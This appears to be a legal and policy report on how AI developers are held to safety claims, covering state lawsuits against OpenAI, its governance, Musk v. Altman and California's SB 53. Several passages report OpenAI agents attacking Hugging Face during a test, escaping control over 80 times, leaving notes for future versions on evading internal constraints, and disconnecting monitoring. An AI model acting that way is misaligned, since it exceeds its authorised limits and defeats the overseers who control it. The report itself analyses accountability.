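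On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The states accuse OpenAI of designing ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it, and then letting it reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and help users plan violence. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026).

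Brenna Bird, Iowa's attorney general, made the most direct claim of deception, accusing OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while it coached people to commit suicide. When she announced the suit, she also quoted OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, as reported by Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. The remark does not help show that OpenAI hid the dangers, since Altman was, if anything, admitting to them in public, although few parents choosing an app for a child would have read the interview.

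OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It pointed to ChatGPT for Teens, which it had introduced in August with stronger safeguards. Users must be at least 13, and those under 18 need a parent's permission. OpenAI also said that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten teenage users use it to learn, find information, build skills or get things done.

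Outsiders cannot yet check the new claims in this reply, because OpenAI holds the usage records. Even if the average is accurate, it does not answer the allegation. If 95 of every 100 teenagers used ChatGPT for five minutes a day and the other five used it for three hours, the average would be just under 14 minutes. The states are mainly concerned about heavy users like those five. In discovery, the states could ask for the full spread of usage and any internal research on what happened to the heaviest users.

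No court has yet found any of the statements in the nine suits false, and OpenAI can still ask judges to dismiss the claims. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by nearly every state, ending a trial, and agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram. That success may encourage the states suing OpenAI. OpenAI could also settle, and the public might then get stronger safeguards for children without learning whether the company had misled their parents.

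### What subpoenas have produced

Unlike most claimants, state attorneys general can use an investigative subpoena to demand a company's internal documents before they sue, even if they have no inside information. New York's attorney general served one on OpenAI in June for a coalition of 42 states, asking about its advertising, its treatment of children and older people, and "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In August, Alabama began investigating whether OpenAI had broken the state's deceptive trade practices law in connection with its models' attack on Hugging Face. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), the Alabama Attorney General's Office published its subpoena for all potentially relevant documents and data.

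California has gone furthest. It served its own subpoena in late September, and on 16 November it sued OpenAI over the company's claims about how it runs its experiments. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models in secure, constantly monitored environments, but that the environment was flawed and the monitoring inadequate. Hundreds of AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned what its models had done only when Hugging Face told it days later.

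California says OpenAI has also admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company seems to have disclosed this because the attorney general could insist on an answer. But the state complains that OpenAI otherwise sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Enforcing a subpoena means going to court, and a company with good lawyers can spend months arguing about what it has to hand over.

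*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer. That may well be true, but it doesn't address whether the company's earlier assurances were accurate. Whether those assurances can be disproved will depend largely on how exact they were. If OpenAI had promised that staff would detect an escape within an hour, the delay at Hugging Face would have disproved it. A promise of robust monitoring is more open to argument, because the company can say that it monitored its models seriously and that the monitoring failed.

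### A suit that takes the developers at their word

Four days before California sued, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in the same San Francisco court. Public Citizen, one of the four, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). Unlike the states, which accuse a developer of making false reassurances, the nonprofits argue that the developers' warnings are true.

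Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), written for the nonprofits, collects these warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk of SpaceX has spoken of "civilization destruction", and Google DeepMind has published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The complaint also includes Anthropic's remark about the insurance industry, which the company had filed only days earlier. The nonprofits conclude that the companies are knowingly endangering the public with systems they cannot control, and ask for an order stopping them from developing or deploying new models.

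California's unfair competition law covers unlawful and unfair business practices as well as deceptive ones, so the four nonprofits do not need to prove that anyone lied. They are asking for an injunction because private claimants cannot obtain damages or civil penalties under the law. Public officials can seek penalties, as California's attorney general does in his own suit under the same law.

The nonprofits also have to establish standing, which requires a private claimant to have lost money or property because of the practice. They say dangerous AI has forced them to divert resources from planned work, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (2026). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023, in a doctors' association's suit against the insurer Aetna. The argument may be harder to make for a group such as the Alliance for Secure AI,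 one of the four nonprofits, whose planned work was already about the dangers of AI.

Even with standing, the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge to halt a central activity of five very large companies, partly on the basis of predictions. The executives' estimates are weak support for such an order. Amodei's 25% is a personal judgement, and he did not say it was the risk from Anthropic's next model. The cyberattacks the nonprofits list are stronger evidence because they have already happened, but a court could respond to them with a narrower order, such as one specifying how companies must contain models during tests.

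### Precise claims, vague claims and silence

The nonprofits' suit also gives executives a reason to say less about danger, as the states' suits do for safety. Penalties for false statements may lead companies to replace exact statements with vague ones, which courts tend to dismiss as puffery.

Workado advertised its detector as 98% accurate and as "one of the most trusted", in wording quoted by CyberScoop. A tester could refute the first claim in an afternoon, but it is hard to say what would refute the second. A company that made only claims like the second would have been a much less attractive target for the FTC.

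Honest companies are also tempted to make vague claims. Suppose a developer has measured how often its model refuses dangerous requests, and expects to earn an extra $1 million by advertising the figure instead of the phrase "industry-leading protections". If there is a 4% chance that a court will later find its description of the test misleading, at a cost of $40 million, the expected cost is $1.6 million. This exceeds the extra earnings, so the developer does better to use the phrase, and customers don't get the accurate figure.

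The substantiation rule reduces this problem by protecting companies that can produce their evidence. If good records of the test cut the chance of losing in court from 4% to 1%, the expected cost falls to $400,000 and the developer will publish the figure. A company without such records gets no protection and has to stay vague, so a precise claim is a sign that evidence exists. Large customers can strengthen this effect by refusing to buy without a specific promise in the contract.

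Even a vague claim can create legal risk, because consumer protection law generally considers the overall impression an advertisement makes and covers omissions. Florida cites the words "core to our mission", but it also argues that OpenAI, having presented ChatGPT as safe for families, had to warn them about the dangers it knew of. If courts accept this argument, companies that make general reassuring statements will also have to disclose the dangers they know of, and some might prefer to say nothing.

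Regulators find it harder to act when a company stays silent, because the law on deception does not usually require a company to discuss a subject it has never raised. California now bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, but such a ban does not by itself require developers to publish safety figures. Securities law requires listed companies to report specific figures, such as annual profit, so they cannot simply describe their results as "strong". AI developers still mostly choose which safety results to publish.

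## OpenAI's mission: who can hold its directors to it

OpenAI makes a claim about its purpose as well as its products. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, gives its mission as "to ensure artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Nobody could refute this claim about its purpose as a tester could refute an accuracy figure, because OpenAI has not specified what would count as failure. But OpenAI began as a charity, and a charity's directors have a legal duty to pursue its stated purpose, so a court can consider whether they did if somebody with standing brings the case.

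| Period | Legal form | To whom directors owed duties | Who could sue over the mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Charity | The charity and its mission | The attorneys general of Delaware and California, and perhaps a donor who had attached conditions to a gift |
| 2019–2025 | Charity running a capped-profit company | The charity and its mission, ahead of investors' profits | The same |
| Since October 2025 | Foundation controlling a public benefit corporation | The Foundation's directors: the Foundation, its mission and the public. The company's directors: the company and its shareholders, with special rules on the mission | The attorneys general, mainly through the Foundation, and shareholders with a large enough stake |

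OpenAI has also changed the wording of its mission in its filings. In 2016 its stated goal was to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", according to Fortune's review of the filings (2026). Later filings dropped that phrase and eventually the word "safely". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor who studies how nonprofits answer for their conduct, told the magazine that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety without an explicit mention of it. However, the legally binding wording is in the charity's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI agreed to leave that wording unchanged when it restructured.

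### From charity to public benefit corporation

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charities that operate in that state, wherever they are incorporated. Members of the public can only ask these officials to act. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI accused them of "serious misconceptions" in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025).

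In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits, with anything above the cap going to the charity. The charity's directors also managed this company, so their duty to the mission covered its business decisions, and OpenAI told investors that the mission came before their returns. In November 2023 the directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. No court had limited the board's authority, but the directors could not use it without wrecking the organisation they were supposed to run.

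In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its charity from its business. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would fund work in areas such as health care and education. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that includes a former OpenAI employee, points out that the attorneys general would then have had no power over the company under charity law. Only shareholders could have sued if the company ignored the mission.

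Both attorneys general pressed OpenAI to change the plan, and in May 2025 it announced that the charity would stay in control. The attorneys general spent the following months reviewing the new version. In a September letter quoted by MLex, they told OpenAI's board that the charitable mission required the safe deployment of AI and that their offices would enforce this. OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held 27%, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025).

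### What OpenAI promised the two states

The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records OpenAI's commitments to the state, and Delaware obtained nearly identical ones. The most important is that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The company's certificate of incorporation also contains this rule. On other issues, the directors can weigh profit against the mission.

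The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a model's release even if the model's measured risk is below the threshold at which OpenAI's rules would block it. The committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and must receive all the safety information its directors get.

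Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them. Shareholders can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months by a two-thirds vote, and Not For Private Gain warns that investors could use this power against directors they consider too committed to the mission.

The Foundation has its own reasons to favour OpenAI's growth. Its assets had reached $167 billion by December 2026, making it the largest charity in the United States, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Most of that wealth depends on the value of OpenAI, and the Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A committee that delays a profitable model could therefore leave its own charity with less money for work such as curing diseases.

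Some of the undertakings are easy to check. OpenAI had a year to find a second Foundation director who would not also serve on the company's board. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on AI safety. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, calls this the bare minimum, because the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors sit on both boards. Christiano is willing to criticise OpenAI, though. He wrote on taking up the post that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he also joined the safety committee, according to Syzov (2026) on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

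Other commitments are much harder to check because their exact terms are not public. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right or the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's powers. It also has not explained which decisions count as "safety and security issues". If the company treats the timing of a release as a commercial matter, the rule against considering profit might never apply to that decision.

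### What the states can inspect, and what a breach would cost

Members of the Foundation's board must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. OpenAI must give the attorney general's office "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". It must also hand over the contract with the safety committee, and give 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to certain major changes, such as a change of control. The state can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review those changes.

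The memorandum does not let the state search OpenAI's files, question whichever employees it likes or have experts test a model. The attorney general needs his general investigative powers to do those things, and he had to use those powers after the attack on Hugging Face. He then sued OpenAI, accusing it of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If the accusation is right, the state had not learned what it wanted to know from a year of regular meetings.

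A breach of the memorandum carries no set penalty. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where the attorney general could ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. He agreed not to oppose the restructuring on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and left out nothing material. If that information proves false, he could argue that his agreement no longer holds. But investors put another $122 billion into the company in March 2026, and a judge would be reluctant to unwind a structure that so many people had relied on. An order to fix a particular fault seems much more likely, and is probably the worst that OpenAI's directors can expect.

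The attorney general also has mixed interests. The memorandum that protects safety also includes OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California, and it describes at length the jobs and tax revenue the company brings to the state. An official who forces OpenAI to hold back a product has to consider whether the company might leave the state. These interests have not stopped California from suing the company.

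### What the court decided in Musk's case

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He later left its board and started a rival company, xAI. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, in federal court in California (*Musk v. Altman*).

Two claims reached the jury in the spring of 2026. The first was breach of charitable trust. When someone gives money for a stated charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms, the law may treat the recipient as holding the money in trust for that purpose. The second was unjust enrichment, the claim that Altman and Brockman had profited from assets that belonged to the charity. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping them. He told the jury, "It's not OK to steal a charity," as quoted in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He wanted $150 billion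 paid into a charitable trust and the for-profit structure undone, according to Fortune (2026). He also wanted Altman removed from the board.

Normally a donor gives up control of a gift, and only an attorney general can challenge how the charity uses it. Musk's case depended on showing that he had attached conditions to his gifts. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the restructuring while the case went on, and called it a toss-up whether his gifts had created a trust. In January 2026 she let the claim go to trial, rejecting OpenAI's argument that Musk lacked standing because some of his money had come through intermediaries. A donor could therefore take a dispute over the charity's purpose to trial even though two attorneys general had already accepted the restructuring.

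The trial began on 27 April and lasted three weeks. The nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They stopped at the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as finding "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's view.

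So the court decided only the date by which Musk should have sued, not whether OpenAI had kept to its mission. The jury did not decide whether his gifts had created a trust or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that the jury also did not rule on OpenAI's argument that Musk himself had acted wrongly by trying to hire its staff for a competitor.

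Musk promised to appeal. He said the decision gave people "a free license to loot charities if you can keep the looting quiet", according to *Musk loses OpenAI court battle*. This is an exaggeration. The time limit for such claims generally runs from when the claimant knew or should have known of the wrong, so secrecy tends to extend it. California also gives its attorney general ten years to sue over the misuse of charitable assets. The deadline that ended Musk's case does not bind the attorney general, although his own agreement with OpenAI might hinder a suit.

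### What the documents and testimony revealed

The suit made public much that OpenAI would not have volunteered, including a private journal entry from November 2017. In it, Brockman wrote that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the nonprofit if they turned it into a benefit corporation three months later. The entry suggests that one founder saw a conflict between what they were telling Musk and what they might do, but it does not establish a binding promise. OpenAI says the entry was written during a negotiation in which Musk himself wanted a for-profit company under his control. According to Scripps News, OpenAI's lawyers told the jury that nobody had ever promised to keep it a nonprofit forever.

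Some of the testimony concerned the new structure. When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had called the nonprofit's control "illusory," telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that there was no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the business. Kolter, the safety committee's chair, gave such evidence under oath. He said the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and had held up others by asking for more data before its final review. He also said he had met no resistance.

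Kolter's sworn statement is better evidence than a company blog post, because he risked a perjury charge if he lied. But the public does not know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. Two delays of a day each would be little evidence that the committee could insist on a three-month delay while the company was losing customers to its rivals.

Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, told the court that the public benefit corporation is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". The Foundation had hired its first full-time staff only a few months before the trial. Not For Private Gain (2026) found no public sign that any of them worked on overseeing the company. A committee of part-time directors without its own staff has to rely largely on what the company's employees choose to show it.

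The documents also exposed directors' private interests. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman held more than $2 billion in stakes across about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. He, Brockman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, owned shares in Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. These holdings don't prove that OpenAI paid too much, but they matter legally because Delaware's protection for directors of public benefit corporations depends on their having no personal interest in the decision.

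The Hugging Face attack came two months after the verdict. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity by its AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain grades OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that only the mission may count in safety decisions. The facts don't fully support that grade. They show poor monitoring and bad judgement, but an employee can misjudge a risk without thinking about profit. The rule also applies to directors, who may not have known. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the safety committee before the attack.

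### Who can sue a public benefit corporation

Shareholders are the other people who can go to court. Delaware requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. The affected people cannot sue over this because directors owe them no duty under the statute. Shareholders can sue only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national stock exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares.

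At the $852 billion valuation that investors gave OpenAI in March 2026, a 2% stake is worth about $17 billion. Very few holders have that much, and the largest two are Microsoft and the Foundation. If OpenAI lists its shares, the requirement will drop to $2 million, which 400 people with $5,000 each could meet together. That lower requirement already applies to shareholders in Anthropic, which is listed. Listing increases the pressure for profit, but it also lets far more people bring a claim that the directors have neglected the public.

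Shareholders who sued would have a hard time winning. A director satisfies the balancing duty with any decision that is informed and disinterested, unless it is so unreasonable that no person of sound judgement would approve it. Most shareholders also have no wish to challenge a company for favouring their profits over its public benefit. And they may know too little to sue, because Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report on its public benefit only every two years, and only to its shareholders. OpenAI, however, promised the states a fully public report at least once a year.

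OpenAI's rule on safety decisions is stricter than a duty to balance, and it may be easier to enforce. The 2% threshold applies to suits over balancing. A shareholder who alleged that directors had considered profit in a safety decision could argue that they had violated the company's certificate of incorporation, and that the threshold does not apply. Any damages would still normally go to the company, as they did in the Boeing case over directors' duty of oversight.

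### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation, not a charity, since its founding in 2021. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its purpose. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors. Under the plan Anthropic described, the trust would start by electing one of five directors and elect more as time passed and the company raised money, until it chose a majority. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and pick their own successors. Christiano was one of the first five trustees.

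| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the company's board | Appoints all directors | Elects some directors, rising to a majority |
| Power to stop a release | Yes, through its safety committee | None directly, only through the directors it elects |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nine of 11 directors | Trustees are separate from the board |
| Financial interest in the company | About a quarter of the shares at the restructuring | None |
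| Who can enforce its duties | Attorneys general | The company and some long-standing shareholders |

For years outsiders had only a summary of the agreement governing Anthropic's trust. According to that summary, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, but the summary omitted the percentage required. If the threshold were 70%, and the founders and a few big investors owned that much between them, the trustees could elect directors only as long as those owners were happy with their choices. At 95%, the trust would be very difficult to remove. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, it has to file its certificate of incorporation publicly. The certificate covers the rights of the trust's shares, but not everything in the trustees' agreement.

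Enforcement is also narrower at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote in 2023 that the company could enforce it, as could groups of shareholders who had held enough of the equity for long enough. Both may prefer trustees who don't interfere. A state attorney general can sue Anthropic for deceiving consumers, as she could any business, but does not supervise the trust as she would a charity. No official is therefore responsible for hearing complaints from members of the public who think the trustees have neglected humanity's interests.

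### A binding duty, or more freedom for directors

Some argue that these structures bind a company to its purpose, and in 2020 Brundage and colleagues suggested changing directors' fiduciary duties for this reason. Sceptics reply that a duty to balance several interests mostly gives directors more freedom, because they can defend almost any choice by citing one of those interests.

Suppose a board is considering whether to delay a model for a month of extra safety tests, at a cost of $1 billion in revenue. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company could agree to the delay because an accident might cost more in the long run, and a court would rarely second-guess them. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also agree to it purely for the public's sake, but they could lawfully refuse, because they also have to consider shareholders. The sceptics are therefore right that the form doesn't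 compel directors to be careful in a decision like this one, though it protects those who are. The form matters more when someone wants to buy the company. An ordinary board that has decided to sell must usually seek the best price, while a public benefit corporation's board can prefer a more responsible buyer.

OpenAI's directors, by contrast, are not supposed to consider the $1 billion at all in a safety decision, at least on paper. This constraint is real and unusual, but the mission can justify speed as well as caution. A director who wants to release the model could argue that humanity will benefit sooner from new medicines, or that a less careful rival will otherwise release one first. A director who sincerely believes either argument has not broken the rule, and anyone who claims the real reason was revenue would have to prove it.

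That proof would have to come from records made at the time. Not For Private Gain has asked the attorneys general to require the safety committee to give written reasons for each important decision, showing that it considered only the mission. The memorandum does not require this. California could probably still subpoena minutes and emails, and an email that discussed the quarter's sales just before a release would be strong evidence of a breach. Directors who know this may keep such remarks out of writing, but they would also need a good enough safety argument to record instead.

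## Safety pledges, and the laws that made some of them enforceable

Most developers' promises about safety began as voluntary pledges that nobody could enforce. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House, in *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, called the pledges "a critical step toward developing responsible AI". Among other things, the companies promised to test their models by having insiders and outsiders attack them, to report on the models' capabilities and limits, and to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run a copy of the model. The commitments were to last until regulations covered the same issues.

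*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what the 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company scored a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count, so each company could raise its score by publishing more.

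The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average across three indicators was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies have good reason to keep secret how they protect their model weights from theft, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the scheme, which included no way to monitor the companies and left much of the wording too vague to show what would count as success. A high score has limits too. For example, a company can earn the point for advancing AI safety research whether it spends a thousandth of its budget on the work or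 a fifth.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

That same month, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over the next four years, on aligning AI systems much more intelligent than people. A new Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, would do the work. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. A few days later, Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never come close to receiving the 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips.

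These accounts suggest that OpenAI gave the work a lower priority than its announcement implied, but they do not prove that it broke the promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It had then promised alignment research 20 units by July 2027. It could have supplied five units a year, or one unit a year for three years and 17 in the last. A team that got one unit in its first year would have felt neglected, but the company would still have had three years to supply the other 19. It could also have counted alignment work by other teams toward the 20 units. If OpenAI's total had grown to 1,000 units, the promised 20 would have been 2% of it.

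The pledge was therefore more exact than most, but outsiders could not check it, because OpenAI published neither the total nor the amount the team used. The 2020 report recommended that a developer measure the computing power behind a single project in great detail, which would have supplied one of the two missing figures. If OpenAI had broken the pledge, no one would have had an obvious legal claim either. Its customers had not paid for alignment research, and the researchers who joined the team because of the pledge would have struggled to put a figure on their loss.

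### How little the safety frameworks promised outsiders

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and by late 2025 twelve had done so. In December 2025 *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored these documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores were partly due to companies leaving out measures that others had included.

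One criterion was external audit. The scores below show how much each company promised.

| Company | Score for external audit | What its framework promised |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 90% | Yearly external audits of compliance with the framework |
| Anthropic | 75% | A roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked |
| OpenAI | 50% | Outside validation of security controls and stress tests of safeguards, but no audit of compliance with the framework |
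| Cohere | 25% | Outside attempts to break into its systems |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | 10% each | No concrete commitment to an independent audit |

All twelve scored zero on another criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. Companies can do more than they promise, as Anthropic did when it let METR check its claims about AI-driven research. But they can also stop allowing such checks without breaking any commitment in their frameworks.

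Much of the wording also made the commitments optional. Companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". Some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. California law would soon give these documents legal force.

### What California's SB 53 requires

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, before signing a narrower one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it is the first state statute specifically on the safety and transparency of the most advanced AI. It took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to developers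 with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it "approaches" ten matters, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models it uses internally. The law does not set the thresholds or specify how much outside assessment is enough. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must normally describe and justify each redaction, and it must keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can ask for it later.

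The company must also comply with its framework, which is the law's biggest change from the old pledges. It can still rewrite the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. This means it can loosen a rule before explaining why.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's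 or user's control. The ban would not normally cover a false claim that a chatbot is safe for teenagers, so the states suing OpenAI over such claims rely on consumer protection law.

A statement does not violate the ban if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a company announces that its safeguards blocked every attack in a test, and the test later turns out to have been faulty. The exception protects the company if it had no reason to doubt the result. If its engineers had already reported the fault in a memo that the executives had not read, the executives may have been sincere, but a court could well find the statement unreasonable. The exception covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that fails to follow its framework while sincerely believing that it does.

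### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Employees may know that a statement is false long before a regulator does, and tips uncover more corporate fraud than audits. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing or silencing covered employees who report that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, as long as they have reasonable cause to believe it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

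This protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who overheard something alarming would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. It protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with power over the employee or the problem, but not reports to a newspaper. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the public gets only an annual summary from the attorney general, with identifying details removed.

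Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been hurt, or a catastrophic risk has come true. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls can also count, even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

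SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considered the omission a mistake. Lawmakers had narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, they limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm and added the good-faith exception. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

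State attorneys general meanwhile turned to older laws. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) told the company that it might have violated consumer protection law and other laws. The letter quoted reports that an AI agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Under a rule requiring reports of near misses, the state might have learned of such events before the July attack.

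### A penalty of up to $1 million

Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and the amount depends on how serious the violation is. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours, and the leading developers earn far more.

If the chance of exposure is 20%, one maximum penalty of $1 million has an expected cost of $200,000. To make a false claim worth $10 million unprofitable, the state would have to prove more than 50 violations at the maximum rate. Even if exposure were certain, it would have to prove more than ten. Under the earlier limit of $10 million per violation, it would have had to prove more than five at a 20% chance of exposure.

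As in Florida's suit against OpenAI, the total penalty depends on how courts count violations. If each day of ignoring a safeguard were a separate violation, two months could cost a company about $60 million. If the whole period were one violation, the company could treat the penalty as a minor business expense. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation of a framework is still legally unclear. A finding of dishonesty might also drive away customers or help shareholders who sue over the same statement, and for a listed developer those losses could easily exceed the penalty.

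### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

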